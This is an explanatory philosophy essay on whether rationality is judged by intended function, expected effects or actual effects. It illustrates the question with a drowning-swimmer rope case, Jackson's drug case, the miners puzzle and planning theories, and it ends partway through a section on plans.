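# Whether rationality is judged by an act's intended function or by its effects

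## What is being judged: purpose, expected effect and actual effect

People call an act rational when it makes sense given what the agent wants and the information the agent has. Philosophers, economists and psychologists differ over which feature of an act makes it rational. Some judge the act by its intended function, meaning the job the agent means it to do within a plan, policy or practice. Others judge it by its expected effect, meaning its possible results, each weighted by its probability on the information available when the agent chose. One can also judge it by its actual effect, which is whatever it brought about, foreseen or not. These standards usually lead to the same judgment, but they can lead to different ones when a well-chosen act fails, when a poorly chosen one succeeds by luck, or when a good plan requires a step with worse effects than some alternative.

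Four versions of a story about a drowning swimmer illustrate the disagreement. In each, a woman stands on a jetty holding a rope while a man drowns a few metres away.

- *The clean rescue.* She throws the rope to save him. He catches it and she pulls him in.
- *The short throw.* She throws it to save him, with the same care and from the same spot. It falls short and he drowns.
- *The rubbish throw.* She has not seen him. She is clearing out her boat and throws the rope away as rubbish, though it is sound and she knows she will need it to moor that evening. One end snags on the jetty, the other lands across his arms, and he pulls himself in.
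- *The plank.* She throws it to save him. It goes wide and knocks a loose plank into the water, and he floats to the bank on the plank.

Was it rational to throw the rope? Did the throw succeed as a rescue? And did she save him intentionally, that is, on purpose?

| Version | Rational to throw? | Successful as a rescue? | Did she save him intentionally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rescue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
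| Short throw | Yes | No | No, though she tried |
| Rubbish throw | No | Yes | No |
| Plank | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

Knowing one column does not let you fill in another, except that nobody intentionally saves a man who drowns. The table lacks a foolish rescue that is both successful and intentional, but it would be one if she ignored a boathook at her feet that would have worked, swam out through a current she knew to be dangerous, and brought him back.

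The last column needs care because an act can be intentional under one description but not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of someone who flips a switch, and thereby turns on the light and alerts a burglar. Davidson treats this as one act with three descriptions, and it is intentional only under the first two. Similarly, in the rubbish throw, she intentionally throws away a rope but unintentionally saves a man by doing so. In the plank version she is trying to save him, and the problem is instead the route from her intention to his rescue, which philosophers call a deviant causal chain.

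In his half of Morton and Holdcroft's *The Variety of Rationality* (1985), the philosopher Adam Morton argues that most simple links between intention and rationality, such as "only intentional actions can be rational", are false or badly ambiguous, because "intentional" and "rational" each cover a family of concepts. The rubbish throw supports his view. It was intentional and silly as a way of tidying, but she never considered it as a rescue, so in that respect there was nothing for her to get right or wrong.

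### Four standards

Anyone who calls the short throw rational, even though the man drowned, has already chosen among at least four standards of rationality.

If we judge by *actual effects*, the throw was rational if nothing else she could have done would have turned out better. That standard makes the rubbish throw the best thing she did all day, which is hard to reconcile with how people use the word "rational". *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do* (2009) gives a similar case, in which a man buys a painting without knowing that it is a Picasso and without liking it for any other reason. Because he has no idea that it is a Picasso, that fact cannot make his purchase reasonable, or even intelligible.

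If we judge the throw by its *expected effects given the evidence*, we ask how likely it was to work given the signs available to her, whether or not she paid attention to them. We must also decide whose evidence counts, since a lifeguard in a tower may have evidence that she lacks. Judging by *expected effects given the agent's own beliefs* depends instead on how likely she thought the throw was to work, even if that belief was unjustified.

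These three standards closely resemble distinctions in ethics. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out the senses of "wrong" that Derek Parfit distinguished in *On What Matters*. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong, in that same ordinary sense, supposing that we held the beliefs our evidence decisively supports and that they were true. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if our actual beliefs were true. Taken literally, these definitions suit people who believe things outright. A woman who thinks her throw has a seven in ten chance of reaching him doesn't believe outright that it will, so her case requires probabilities.

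Expected utility theory supplies them. Its basic slogan, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* puts it, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. For an act *a*:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, P(s) is its probability, and u(a, s) is a number for how good the result of doing *a* would be in that state. The formula multiplies P(s) by u(a, s) for each state and adds up the results.

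On the jetty, score the man's survival at 100 and his death at 0. Two states matter: either her throw can reach him or it can't. Suppose the probability that it can is 0.7. Then

EU(throw) = 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

She could instead run for a lifebuoy at the far end of the jetty. Say he has an even chance of staying afloat that long, so that running is worth 50 whichever state holds:

EU(run) = 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 50

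So she should throw the rope. The 70 is the expected effect of throwing, not a possible outcome, since he either lives or drowns. Nothing that happens after she lets go of the rope can change that number, so her choice is judged the same whether the throw saves him or falls short.

The formula does not specify where P comes from, and her beliefs and the evidence can give different values. Suppose she faces a strong headwind, and anyone who attended to it would put the chance of the rope reaching him at 0.3. She ignores the wind and sticks with 0.7. Throwing still scores 70 and beats running if P comes from her beliefs, but it scores 30 and loses if P comes from the evidence. If the rope reaches him anyway, throwing is the better choice judged by its actual effects.

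The same formula gives all three standards if we change P. We can use her own probabilities, those the evidence supports, or probability 1 for the actual state, which leaves only the actual effects. The numbers are open to dispute in each case. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry in the same encyclopedia on rivals to expected utility, lists imprecise probabilities and risk aversion among the challenges to the theory. Both could apply here because she may have no exact figure like 0.7 in mind, and some theorists would allow her to value a gamble below its average.

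The remaining standard, *place in a plan or policy*, replaces the single act *a* with the plan or policy it belongs to. If she throws the rope ten metres upstream of the man, the throw makes good sense as the first step of a plan to let the current carry the rope down to him, but a judge who doesn't know the plan will see a hopeless miss. Judging by the plan and judging by expected effects still give the same verdict here, once one counts the later steps. The verdicts may differ when she is following a general policy, such as a lifeguard's drill that forbids entering the water, on an occasion when entering the water would have done more good.

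Moral theories differ in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism includes views on which an act's rightness depends only on its own consequences, and others on which it depends on the consequences of something related, such as a general rule requiring acts of that kind. According to Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that acting rationally requires acting morally, while conceding that we may know acting morally to be worse for us. Sergio Tenenbaum, whose theory Mayr (2023) discusses, drops both the demand to maximize and the moment-by-moment assessment of rationality.

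A simpler reason to look beyond the single moment is that expected utility, as Morton points out, relates an act to the beliefs and desires someone holds at one time. It does not by itself settle how those should change before the person acts. A woman who decides to throw, loses her nerve, decides again and freezes could be coherent at every instant and still never throw anything.

### Rational, right, successful, blameless

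Several other words of praise are close in meaning to "rational", and arguments about standards often turn out to be about which word is meant.

An act can be right in the sense that it is what there is most reason to do. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) holds that facts provide reasons, whereas the rationality of an act depends on beliefs. If you falsely believe that your hotel is on fire, it may be rational for you to jump into the canal, but you have no reason to jump and only think you do. Conversely, if a dangerous treatment would save your life but you don't know that it would, you have most reason to take it, even though doing so would be irrational. The rubbish throw is like the treatment case, because the drowning man was an excellent reason to throw the rope, but she knew nothing about him.

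Some consequentialists make the same distinction about rightness. Objective rightness depends on an act's actual consequences, while subjective rightness depends on its expected ones. *Consequentialism* (2020) illustrates the need for this distinction with a rescuer who saves an infant who might, for all anyone knows, grow up to do enormous harm. In these terms, people aim for whatever will actually turn out best by choosing the option with the best prospects. Someone who says that actual effects make an act rational and someone who says they make it objectively right may therefore agree about every case and disagree only about which word to use. Parfit's usage seems better, if only because without it there is no short way to say what was wrong with the rubbish throw.

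An act is successful if its result matches its aim. The short throw was rational but unsuccessful. The rubbish throw was, strictly speaking, successful because it got rid of a rope, and the rescue was a lucky side effect.

The Philosophers' Magazine separates blame from the other judgments with a series of cases about a baby's candy. In the first, someone takes the candy and throws it in the dirt for fun, unaware that it contains a deadly poison. He has saved the child's life, but he still deserves criticism for selfishness. In another, he kindly leaves the baby its candy and the child dies, though he displayed good character. In a third, he notices a label reading "POISONOUS TO INFANTS" and fails to draw the conclusion, which is a failure to use his evidence. Blame doesn't follow intention either. Morton observes that nobody blames the agent for many intentional acts with foreseen bad results,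 and that the agent is responsible for some accidents. A burglar with a careful plan may be entirely rational and very much to blame, while a child who panics and throws both ends of the rope is neither rational nor to blame.

One proposal is to use a single "ought" and specify whether it is relative to all the facts, the agent's evidence or her beliefs. The Philosophers' Magazine rejects this on the ground that "given only" makes no sense. Given only that a child is drowning in the pond in front of you, it seems you ought to jump in. But that answer assumes that two other children aren't drowning in the pond behind you, which is itself a relevant fact that "given only" was supposed to exclude. This is a good objection to making "ought" relative to a single fact, but it looks weaker against making it relative to a whole set of probabilities, because such a set already includes the probability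 that anyone is drowning behind you.

### Whose assumption?

People also judge an act by its assumed role, which is what someone believes it does in its larger context, whether or not they are right. The term is ambiguous because that person may be the agent or an observer. Suppose she throws the rope believing that a friend has already launched a boat, so the rope need only keep the man afloat until it arrives. She assumes her throw is the first half of a two-part rescue, but no boat is coming. In the rubbish example, a passer-by who sees only the rope landing across the man's arms would assume the throw was a rescue, while she assumes she is tidying up. If they argue about whether the act's assumed role was sensible, they are arguing about two different roles.

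An observer's account of an act can also be right when the agent never thought of it that way. Morton cites James Joyce's remark that T. S. Eliot had made English poetry an occupation for grown-up men. Eliot may never have set out to do this. But if Joyce was right, this was more than an incidental effect, because Eliot's poetic intentions had evolved in that direction for some ten years and had guided his work. The passer-by can't say anything similar, because nothing in how she handled the rope was aimed at a rescue.

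### Three tasks for a theory of rationality

No standard has won, partly because people want a theory of rationality for different purposes. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, in a 2009 book on decision theory, names three: guiding action, assessing it against a norm, and explaining or predicting it. According to Bermúdez, as Kibble reports in *Communication Breakdown?*, decision theorists are most interested in guidance, many philosophers think of rationality as assessment, and psychologists and economists mostly want explanation.

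If a theory of rationality is meant to guide action, that is a reason to judge acts by the agent's own beliefs. The woman on the jetty has to decide now, and a fact she doesn't know can't help her. In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, her review of the book, Buchak (2009) considers it fundamental that any theory an agent can use must filter everything through that agent's beliefs.

Assessing a decision involves more than the agent's beliefs. An instructor reviewing the rescue will ask whether the woman reasoned well from what she believed, and also whether she set up the problem properly, including whether she noticed the lifebuoy and was right to ignore the wind. Answering the second question requires at least the evidence standard, and some versions of the theory also require facts about what is good that she could not have used in deciding.

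Explaining an act again requires the agent's beliefs, including mistaken ones. If she throws a rope to a floating log, the explanation is that she took the log for a man. It also requires knowing how she describes the outcomes. Buchak recounts an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. People tend to choose saving 200 for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. But they tend to gamble when the same options are described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. A theory for assessing these choices should treat the two descriptions as the same outcome, but explaining the choices requires treating them as different outcomes.

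Suppose someone would like to go to a bar and not drink, but knows that she will want a drink once she is there. She can stay at home, or she can resolve not to drink, go, and stick to her resolution, which decision theorists call resolute choice. Someone assessing her life as a whole may well admire the resolute choice. But at the bar she has only her present preferences to act on, and if those now favour a drink, it is hard to see what would move her to defer to her earlier ones. Bermúdez (2010), in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, concludes that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective but could guide someone only from another. On this view, the standard of keeping to a plan is better suited to assessing choices than to guiding them.

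Bermúdez draws a stronger conclusion in the book. He argues that no way of filling out decision theory serves all three tasks, and that because the tasks depend on one another, none of them can be served alone either. Buchak finds the first claim mostly convincing and the second puzzling. If assessment draws on facts that the agent cannot use, then its force can't come entirely from its usefulness in deliberation, and a theory might assess well while guiding badly. She finds this option more compelling than the alternative, which is to assess people only on what they do with the facts available to them. Under that alternative, overlooking the lifebuoy would still be a fault, but it would not be irrational.

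## Judging an act by its actual or expected effects

There are serious arguments for judging rationality by actual effects, even though the rubbish throw makes that standard look hopeless. One starts from what people want when they deliberate. The woman on the jetty wants the man to live. She attends to the wind and the length of her rope because they affect whether he will, and she has no separate wish to do whatever her evidence favours. If she wanted only to do what her evidence favours, she would have no reason to look for more of it.

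Another argument concerns advice. Suppose that as she draws back her arm to throw the rope, a stranger who knows that it has rotted through shouts, "No, use the boathook!" He is correcting her without claiming that she has misread her evidence, and he is right because the rope is rotten. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, cite the philosopher Judith Thomson, who thinks that when someone asks for her moral advice, she has to find out what is true as well as what he believes.

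Someone who ties "ought" to the agent's evidence might answer that the shout gives the woman new evidence, so the advice becomes true as she hears it. Kolodny and MacFarlane raise two objections. First, if she was speaking about her old evidence and he about her new evidence, both are right, and his "No" does not contradict what she said. Second, if she has good reason to think he is a liar, his shout may give her no evidence about the rope, yet he can still rationally believe that she ought to use the boathook.

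These are good points about advice, but the stranger need not think she was irrational. He may well think she chose sensibly for someone who didn't know about the rope.

An obvious objection to judging acts by their actual effects is that people can't know those effects in advance, so they can't use them to choose. Railton (1984) answers a version of this objection by separating two views. *Objective consequentialism* is the view that an act is right if it would in fact promote the good more than any other act available to the agent. *Subjective consequentialism* is the view that whenever people face a choice, they should try to work out which act would most promote the good, and then try to do it. Despite its name, subjective consequentialism is about how to think before acting, not a test of subjective rightness.

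The two views differ because trying to work out the best act can itself have bad effects. In some emergencies, anyone who stops to calculate will act too late. A timid employee may know that if he deliberates about asking for a raise, he will lose his nerve, and a tightrope walker does better not to reflect on the value of concentration. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to acting for the best and uses whatever habits of thought get him closest to it. Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people don't follow a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and he sees no contradiction in this, because whether a moral theory is true is a separate question from whether people should accept it.

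A standard for judging acts need not also be a method for choosing them. This removes one objection to judging acts by their actual effects, but it is not a reason to prefer actual effects to expected ones. Railton states his view in terms of actual outcomes but notes that his main arguments would also work with expected value.

### The doctor and the miners

*Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) describes a case in which the difference between actual and expected effects matters. A doctor has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will partly relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. We can score partial relief at 90, a cure at 100 and death at −1,000, and treat B and C as equally likely to be the cure.

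| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

The expected value of −450 is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000). She should obviously prescribe A. But she knows that A is not the best drug, because whichever other drug is the cure would do better by 10. If an act were rational only when its actual effects were the best available, A would be the only drug she could be certain was irrational to prescribe.

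The exact numbers matter little. At even odds, A has the higher expected value as long as the wrong drug's result scores below 80. If death scores −1,000, she would need to be more than 99 per cent sure which drug was the cure for gambling to make sense.

Defenders of judging acts by their actual effects have long had a reply for ordinary uncertainty. G. E. Moore, whom Kolodny and MacFarlane quote, held that we can be justified in saying things we don't know to be true, provided they are very probably true. So a doctor could be justified in saying she ought to prescribe a drug because it is probably the best one. This reply doesn't help in Jackson's case, since drug A has no chance of being the best. A doctor who picked whichever drug was most likely to be best would choose between B and C at random.

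Kolodny and MacFarlane borrow a diagnosis from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Facts about which act is best give only a ranking, but a choice under uncertainty also depends on how much better or worse the results are. Suppose the wrong drug worked only a little less well than A, scoring 85 instead of −1,000. The drugs would rank the same in each column of the table, but B and C would now each have an expected utility of 92.5, and the doctor should gamble on one of them. Kolodny and MacFarlane's own example is a driver nearing a blind crossroads on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, in which case it would be best to speed through, but he still shouldn't do it. If he risked only a splash from a puddle, speeding through might be justified, even with the same odds and ranking.

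Expected utility can explain the doctor's interest in the truth, which seemed to support judging by actual effects. If a test would tell her which drug was the cure, she could prescribe that drug and score 100 instead of 90, so the test is worth running if it lowers her score by less than 10. So she has a reason to look for facts even if her choice is judged by the evidence she has when she makes it.

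Philosophers disagree about how much the case proves. Zimmerman (2008) uses it in *Living with Uncertainty* to attack the objective view of moral obligation, which holds that people ought to do whatever is actually best. He prefers the prospective view, which holds that they ought to do whatever has the best prospects given their available evidence. As Smith (2011) reconstructs his argument in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, it relies on the premise that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. A conscientious doctor would prescribe the safe drug. If the objective view were true and she knew it, she would be deliberately doing wrong, so the objective view must be false.

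Zimmerman needs Jackson's case for this, because a merely risky choice isn't enough. In his later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, he grants that a doctor who accepts the objective view and withholds a risky drug may only think, "I don't know what I ought to do," without believing that she is doing wrong. Jackson's doctor, if she accepts the objective view, must believe that she is doing wrong.

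Smith replies that the same argument would also refute the prospective view. She imagines Harry, a doctor whose patient has a tremor. He can do nothing or choose between two treatments, and he has no idea how probable the various results are. The worst possible outcome has a value of −30 if he does nothing, and −110 or −160 if he treats her, because either treatment might leave her without the use of a hand. A reliable senior colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value, but not which treatment does. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would still do nothing. Zimmerman's reasoning would then imply that the prospective view is false and that people ought to minimize the worst possible loss. The same argument could be made against that view, using a rule that requires even less information. She concludes that the argument cannot establish any account of obligation.

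Harry's case is less clear than the original, since he has just learned that at least one treatment is a better bet than doing nothing, and he might reasonably go back and ask which. Smith's criticism of the argument still seems right, but it doesn't make drug B any more sensible. Claire Field reports widespread agreement that someone who cares appropriately about moral value would choose the safe option in cases like Jackson's. The dispute is over whether that option is also the morally right one. Neither her point nor Smith's changes the verdict on rationality. That verdict doesn't favor expected utility over other rules either, because a doctor who cared only about avoiding the worst result would also prescribe A.

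Donald Regan had published a case with the same structure in 1980, and Parfit later took it up. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten live, and if they block the other one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water half fills both shafts and kills only the miner lowest down. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain.

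Kolodny and MacFarlane use the case to set a puzzle about "ought". The rescuers will naturally accept that if the miners are in A, they ought to block A, and that if the miners are in B, they ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, yet they ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by denying that modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q", is always valid. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, replies that one can solve the puzzle without giving up the rule. Caso (2025), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, takes up Kolodny and MacFarlane's description of how "ought" works in deliberation.

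A defender of actual effects can avoid the puzzle by distinguishing what someone ought to do from what it is rational for them to do. On this view, the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in, but it is rational for them to block neither. This fits Parfit's distinction between what we have reason to do and what it is rational to do. However, the defender must then give up the claim that actual effects settle whether an act is rational.

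The reply has a drawback as an account of "ought". Rescuers who ask "What ought we to do?" want an answer they can act on, and on this account they know only that the answer is not what they are about to do. The problem is worse when the adviser is only partly informed. In Kolodny and MacFarlane's second version, the adviser doesn't know where the miners are either, but he understands how the water will flow. If the rescuers leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse, sealing A and flooding B. If they block B, all the water will go into A. If they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way, the water will divide, and nine miners will survive wherever they are. So he tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A."

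The adviser can't mean that blocking A is best given all the facts, because leaving both shafts open would save all ten miners if they are in A, and blocking B would save them all if they are in B. Nor can he mean that it is best given the rescuers' evidence, which favours blocking neither. He seems to need a third sense of "ought", and more cases like this would require more senses, which Jackson has called an "annoying profusion of oughts". This is less of a problem for rationality, because the adviser can say that blocking A is the rational choice given what he knows, and that the rescuers' plan was the rational choice given what they knew.

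*A consequentialist distinction between what we ought to do* (2008) defends a compromise on which we ought to do what maximizes actual value, but ought to try to do what maximizes expected value. The doctor then ought to prescribe the cure, but ought to try to do something she knows is different. These claims may be consistent, but only the one about trying helps her decide what to prescribe.

### Petrol and gin

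Working out an act's expected effects requires probabilities, and so far the people in these cases have believed what their evidence supports. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. Williams found it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. If he does drink it, his belief explains why, and he acts rationally given that belief.

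That case separates his belief from the facts, but to separate it from his evidence, we also need to know where he found the bottle. We can score a gin and tonic at 10, a glass of petrol at −500 and going without at 0.

In one version he is in a respectable bar and the bottle has a gin label. Suppose the chance of petrol, given the evidence, is one in ten thousand. Drinking then has an expected utility of about 9.95, so it is rational by both his evidence and his beliefs, and he has been extremely unlucky. In another version he is in a garage, the bottle stands beside a lawnmower, and anyone who thought about it would put the chance of petrol at 0.6. He doesn't think about it and is as confident that the bottle contains gin as he was in the bar. Drinking still has an expected utility of about 9.95 by his own probabilities, but by the evidence it is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 500 = −296.

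*Living with Uncertainty* has a version of the drug case in which each of the three standards leads to a different drug. Drug A would in fact be best for the patient, the doctor believes that B would be, and the available evidence indicates C. Zimmerman holds that the doctor ought to give C.

Standard decision theory, at least as Titelbaum presents it in *Decision Theory*, evaluates acts by the agent's own values and credences, or degrees of belief. By that test the man in the garage chooses well, absurd as that sounds, because his mistake was in what he believed about the bottle. Given that belief, reaching for the tonic was sensible. Most people who call him irrational are probably also judging how he came to that belief, which is a reason to evaluate acts by the agent's evidence instead of his credences.

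One difficulty with the evidence standard is deciding what counts as his evidence. Suppose he is back in the bar with the labelled bottle, but would smell petrol if he bent down and sniffed. It is unclear whether the smell is part of his evidence before he does so. Zimmerman holds that obligation depends on the evidence immediately available to the agent, whether or not the agent uses it, but he admits "with considerable chagrin" that he has little to say about what makes evidence available. Without an account of availability, it is unclear how the evidence standard applies in the bar, though its verdict in the garage is clear.

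### The long run

Expected value is an average of an act's possible results, only one of which will happen. A traditional reason for choosing by it anyway is that people who do so do better in the long run.

A bet on a fair coin pays 200 on heads and loses 100 on tails, so its expected gain is 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = 50. Someone who plays once has a 50% chance of losing money. Someone who plays 100 times can expect to win about 5,000, and ends up behind only if the coin lands heads 33 times or fewer, which has a probability of about one in 2,300.

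This happens because the expected total grows faster than the spread around it. Over *n* plays, the expected total is 50*n* and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 150√*n*. After one play, the spread is three times the expected total. After 100 plays, the expected total is 5,000 and the spread is 1,500, so a loss would require an unusually bad run.

The calculation is a strong argument for accepting all 100 bets, at least for someone who can afford a bad start. A player with only 300 has a one in eight chance of getting tails on the first three tosses, which would leave him broke and unable to make the remaining bets. The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent. If Jackson's doctor gave drug B to 100 such patients at once, and B either cured all of them or killed all of them, the results would not average out, and she would have an even chance of killing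 every patient.

None of this shows that a person offered a single bet should take it. His chance of losing 100 is one half, however well he would do over 99 further bets that he isn't offered. One could reply that the bet is one of many different gambles in his life, which is fair when the stakes are small. That reply is much less convincing for a dangerous operation, or for throwing a rope to a drowning man, where one result can outweigh all the others.

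In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who turned down a single bet of this kind but said he would take a hundred. Samuelson argued that this was inconsistent if the colleague would refuse a single bet however much he had won or lost so far. After 99 tosses, he would face a single bet and refuse it. Knowing this, he should treat the ninety-ninth toss as the last and refuse that too, and so on back to the first. This assumption is strong, because many people who wouldn't risk 100 today would risk it after winning 4,000. But for someone who is that cautious, a tiny chance of losing as much as 10,000 can matter more than a near certainty of coming out ahead.

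Defending expected utility for a single choice requires a different argument. The best-known one starts with conditions on preferences, for example that someone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a short list of these conditions, one can assign utilities to the results so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The proof applies even to a gamble that happens only once. But the utilities come from the person's preferences, so they need not match amounts of money. A man who minds losing 100 more than he would enjoy winning 200 can turn down the coin toss without violating any of the conditions. His reason for maximizing expected utility is then that his preferences should be consistent, which doesn't guarantee that things will go well.

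### When real results make an act rational

Some researchers judge rationality by actual results, but usually by results over many occasions. The biologist Alex Kacelnik distinguishes biological rationality from the rationality that philosophers and psychologists look for in reasoning, and from the consistency of choice that interests economists. An animal is biologically rational if its behavior maximizes its inclusive fitness across the circumstances in which its species evolved. Inclusive fitness is the animal's own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely related they are.

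Suppose a bird flies off whenever a shadow passes over it. Each flight reduces its fitness by 1 unit because it misses some feeding. One shadow in fifty is a hawk, and staying put when a hawk comes reduces its fitness by 1,000. Ignoring shadows would therefore lose the bird 20 units per shadow on average, so fleeing is far better, even though 49 flights in 50 achieve nothing. A typical flight is a mistake if we judge it by its actual effects. Biological rationality is closer to the expected-effects standard, except that P now stands for how often hawks really come. The calculation doesn't depend on the bird's beliefs or evidence, and the bird need not have any beliefs about hawks.

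The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed the idea of ecological rationality, which applies a similar test to rules of thumb. A rule is ecologically rational to the extent that it performs well in the environment where people use it. For example, someone asked which of two foreign cities is larger might pick the one she has heard of. This works where people hear more about big cities than small ones, but it fails where a small town is famous for a disaster. Whether her rule is rational therefore depends on how news coverage relates to city size, which she may never have considered. Because the test applies to the rule rather than to each answer, a single wrong answer is only weak evidence against the rule.

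Both tests leave open whether an individual act can be rational because of how things actually are, without the agent having thought about why. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that it can. He distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. Suppose you notice that the last bus is about to leave, and you run. You might be running to reach it before it goes, or so that the driver will see you and wait. You may have run for a particular reason, and would not have run without it, even though all you felt was dismay at missing the bus. According to Butterfill, infants, dogs and rats act for a purpose in this way, responding to reasons without being aware of them as reasons.

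Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, goes further and makes facts basic to the explanation of all action. Stout denies that we must always analyse an explanation that cites a fact as one that cites a belief. For example, if Boris returns a jacket because he could not afford it, many philosophers would say that the real reason was his belief that he could not afford it. On Stout's account, an action comes from a process that adapts its results to whatever is objectively practically rational, and we can attribute beliefs and intentions only because we can already recognize such processes.

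The man with the petrol is a problem for this account, since drinking petrol is hardly an adaptation to what is objectively rational, and it is hard to explain why he does it without mentioning what he believes. Butterfill thinks that explanations from facts and explanations from beliefs each fit some actions but not all, which seems more plausible. But even Stout's account doesn't make the woman's throw a rational rescue, because she was clearing out her boat and would have thrown the rope in the same direction whether or not anyone was drowning there. A lifeguard who throws a rope before she has time to think, by contrast, will throw it further if the swimmer is further out, and won't throw it at all if the water is empty.

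## Judging an act by its place in a plan

The lifeguard who throws a rope before she has time to think is partway through a rescue, and the rescue is part of a shift she agreed to work. If a bystander asked why she was throwing it, "I'm getting him out" would be a better answer than an estimate of the throw's chances. Some philosophers conclude that we should assess an act like hers through the larger thing it belongs to. Their argument has three premises:

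1. Most acts are steps in something larger, such as a plan, a project or a practice.
2. The agent's reason for taking a step is the part it plays in the larger thing.
3. To assess whether an act is rational, we have to look at the agent's reason for it.

It follows that we should assess most acts through the larger things they belong to.

The weak version of this conclusion is that we need to know someone's plan before we can tell whether a step was well chosen. People who judge acts by their expected effects can accept that, because the plan affects what will happen next. The strong version does conflict with expected utility theory. On this version, a step might be rational because of its place in a plan even though some alternative has better expected effects, and a series of steps might be irrational even though each was the best choice at the time.

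### Where the premises come from

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. It doesn't apply if the agent can truthfully answer, "I did not know I was doing that." Her main example is a man moving his arm up and down. He moves his arm to pump water, pumps to fill the water supply of a house, and fills the supply to poison the people who live there. Each purpose is also a wider description of what he is doing. Anscombe is describing an order among his reasons, not supposing that he recites them to himself. She finds the same order in Aristotle's account of practical reasoning.

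She allows that some acts have no further reason. A man may drum his fingers "for no particular reason", for example. But if people could never give any other answer to the question "Why?", she argues, the question in her sense wouldn't exist, and neither would intentional action. Some acts must therefore be steps in something larger. She doesn't infer that everything a person does leads up to a single final end, and she criticizes an Aristotelian argument for that claim.

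Her account also implies that someone can't do P in order that Q while accepting that Q won't happen if he does P. A woman who is sure her rope is too short to reach a man can throw it in despair, but not in order to pull him in. So an act's intended function depends on what the agent thinks the act can bring about.

Michael Thompson, a more recent philosopher of action, emphasizes explanations in which the larger act is already under way. "I'm cracking eggs because I'm making an omelette" explains the cracking without mentioning a desire or a belief. Thompson thinks even simple acts have this structure. Someone who pushes a stone across a yard first pushes it halfway, and he does so because he is pushing it across. If Thompson is right, nearly any act that takes time contains steps, which makes them much more common than the word "plan" suggests.

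The larger activity that an act belongs to need not aim at a result. The sociologist Max Weber distinguished instrumentally rational action, in which people choose means according to how they expect things and other people to behave, from value-rational action, which they perform because they believe in the value of acting that way, whatever its prospects of success. Suppose a widow keeps a vigil at her husband's grave each year without expecting it to bring anything about. She lights a candle there because doing so is part of the vigil. Examples like this count against the view that a plan, and each step in it, is only as good as its expected effects. Weber also pointed out that the more unconditionally someone is devoted to such a value, the less consequences influence him, and so the more irrational he looks by the instrumental standard.

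Michael Bratman's theory of planning starts from the fact that people can't work everything out at the moment of acting. A woman who has decided to sail to an island on Saturday turns down a lunch invitation, looks up the tides and doesn't reconsider the trip every morning. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (Mintoff 2002) lists the roles Bratman gives an intention like hers. It controls what she does when the time comes, unless something interferes. It tends to persist, although new information such as a storm warning can lead her to reconsider. It also leads her to rule out conflicting plans and to reason about means, so her reason for looking up the tides is a decision she has already made.

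*Precis of Rational Powers in Action* (Tenenbaum, 2023) describes a theory of rationality based on actions that take time. Decision theory, as Tenenbaum presents it, starts from a person's preferences at one moment and ends in a choice at that moment. His *extended theory* starts and ends with actions, as in "I am making a cake, so I am making the batter." It includes a principle for deriving means from ends, and it forbids pursuing conflicting ends.

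In his example, baking a cake has gaps. The baker turns on the oven, checks the cat, whips the eggs, listens to the radio and measures the flour. Checking the cat isn't a means to the cake, but the cake still limits what he can do in the gaps, so he turns down a friend who wants help moving house. The baker's end is also indeterminate, because nothing settles in advance exactly how tasty the cake must be or when it must be ready.

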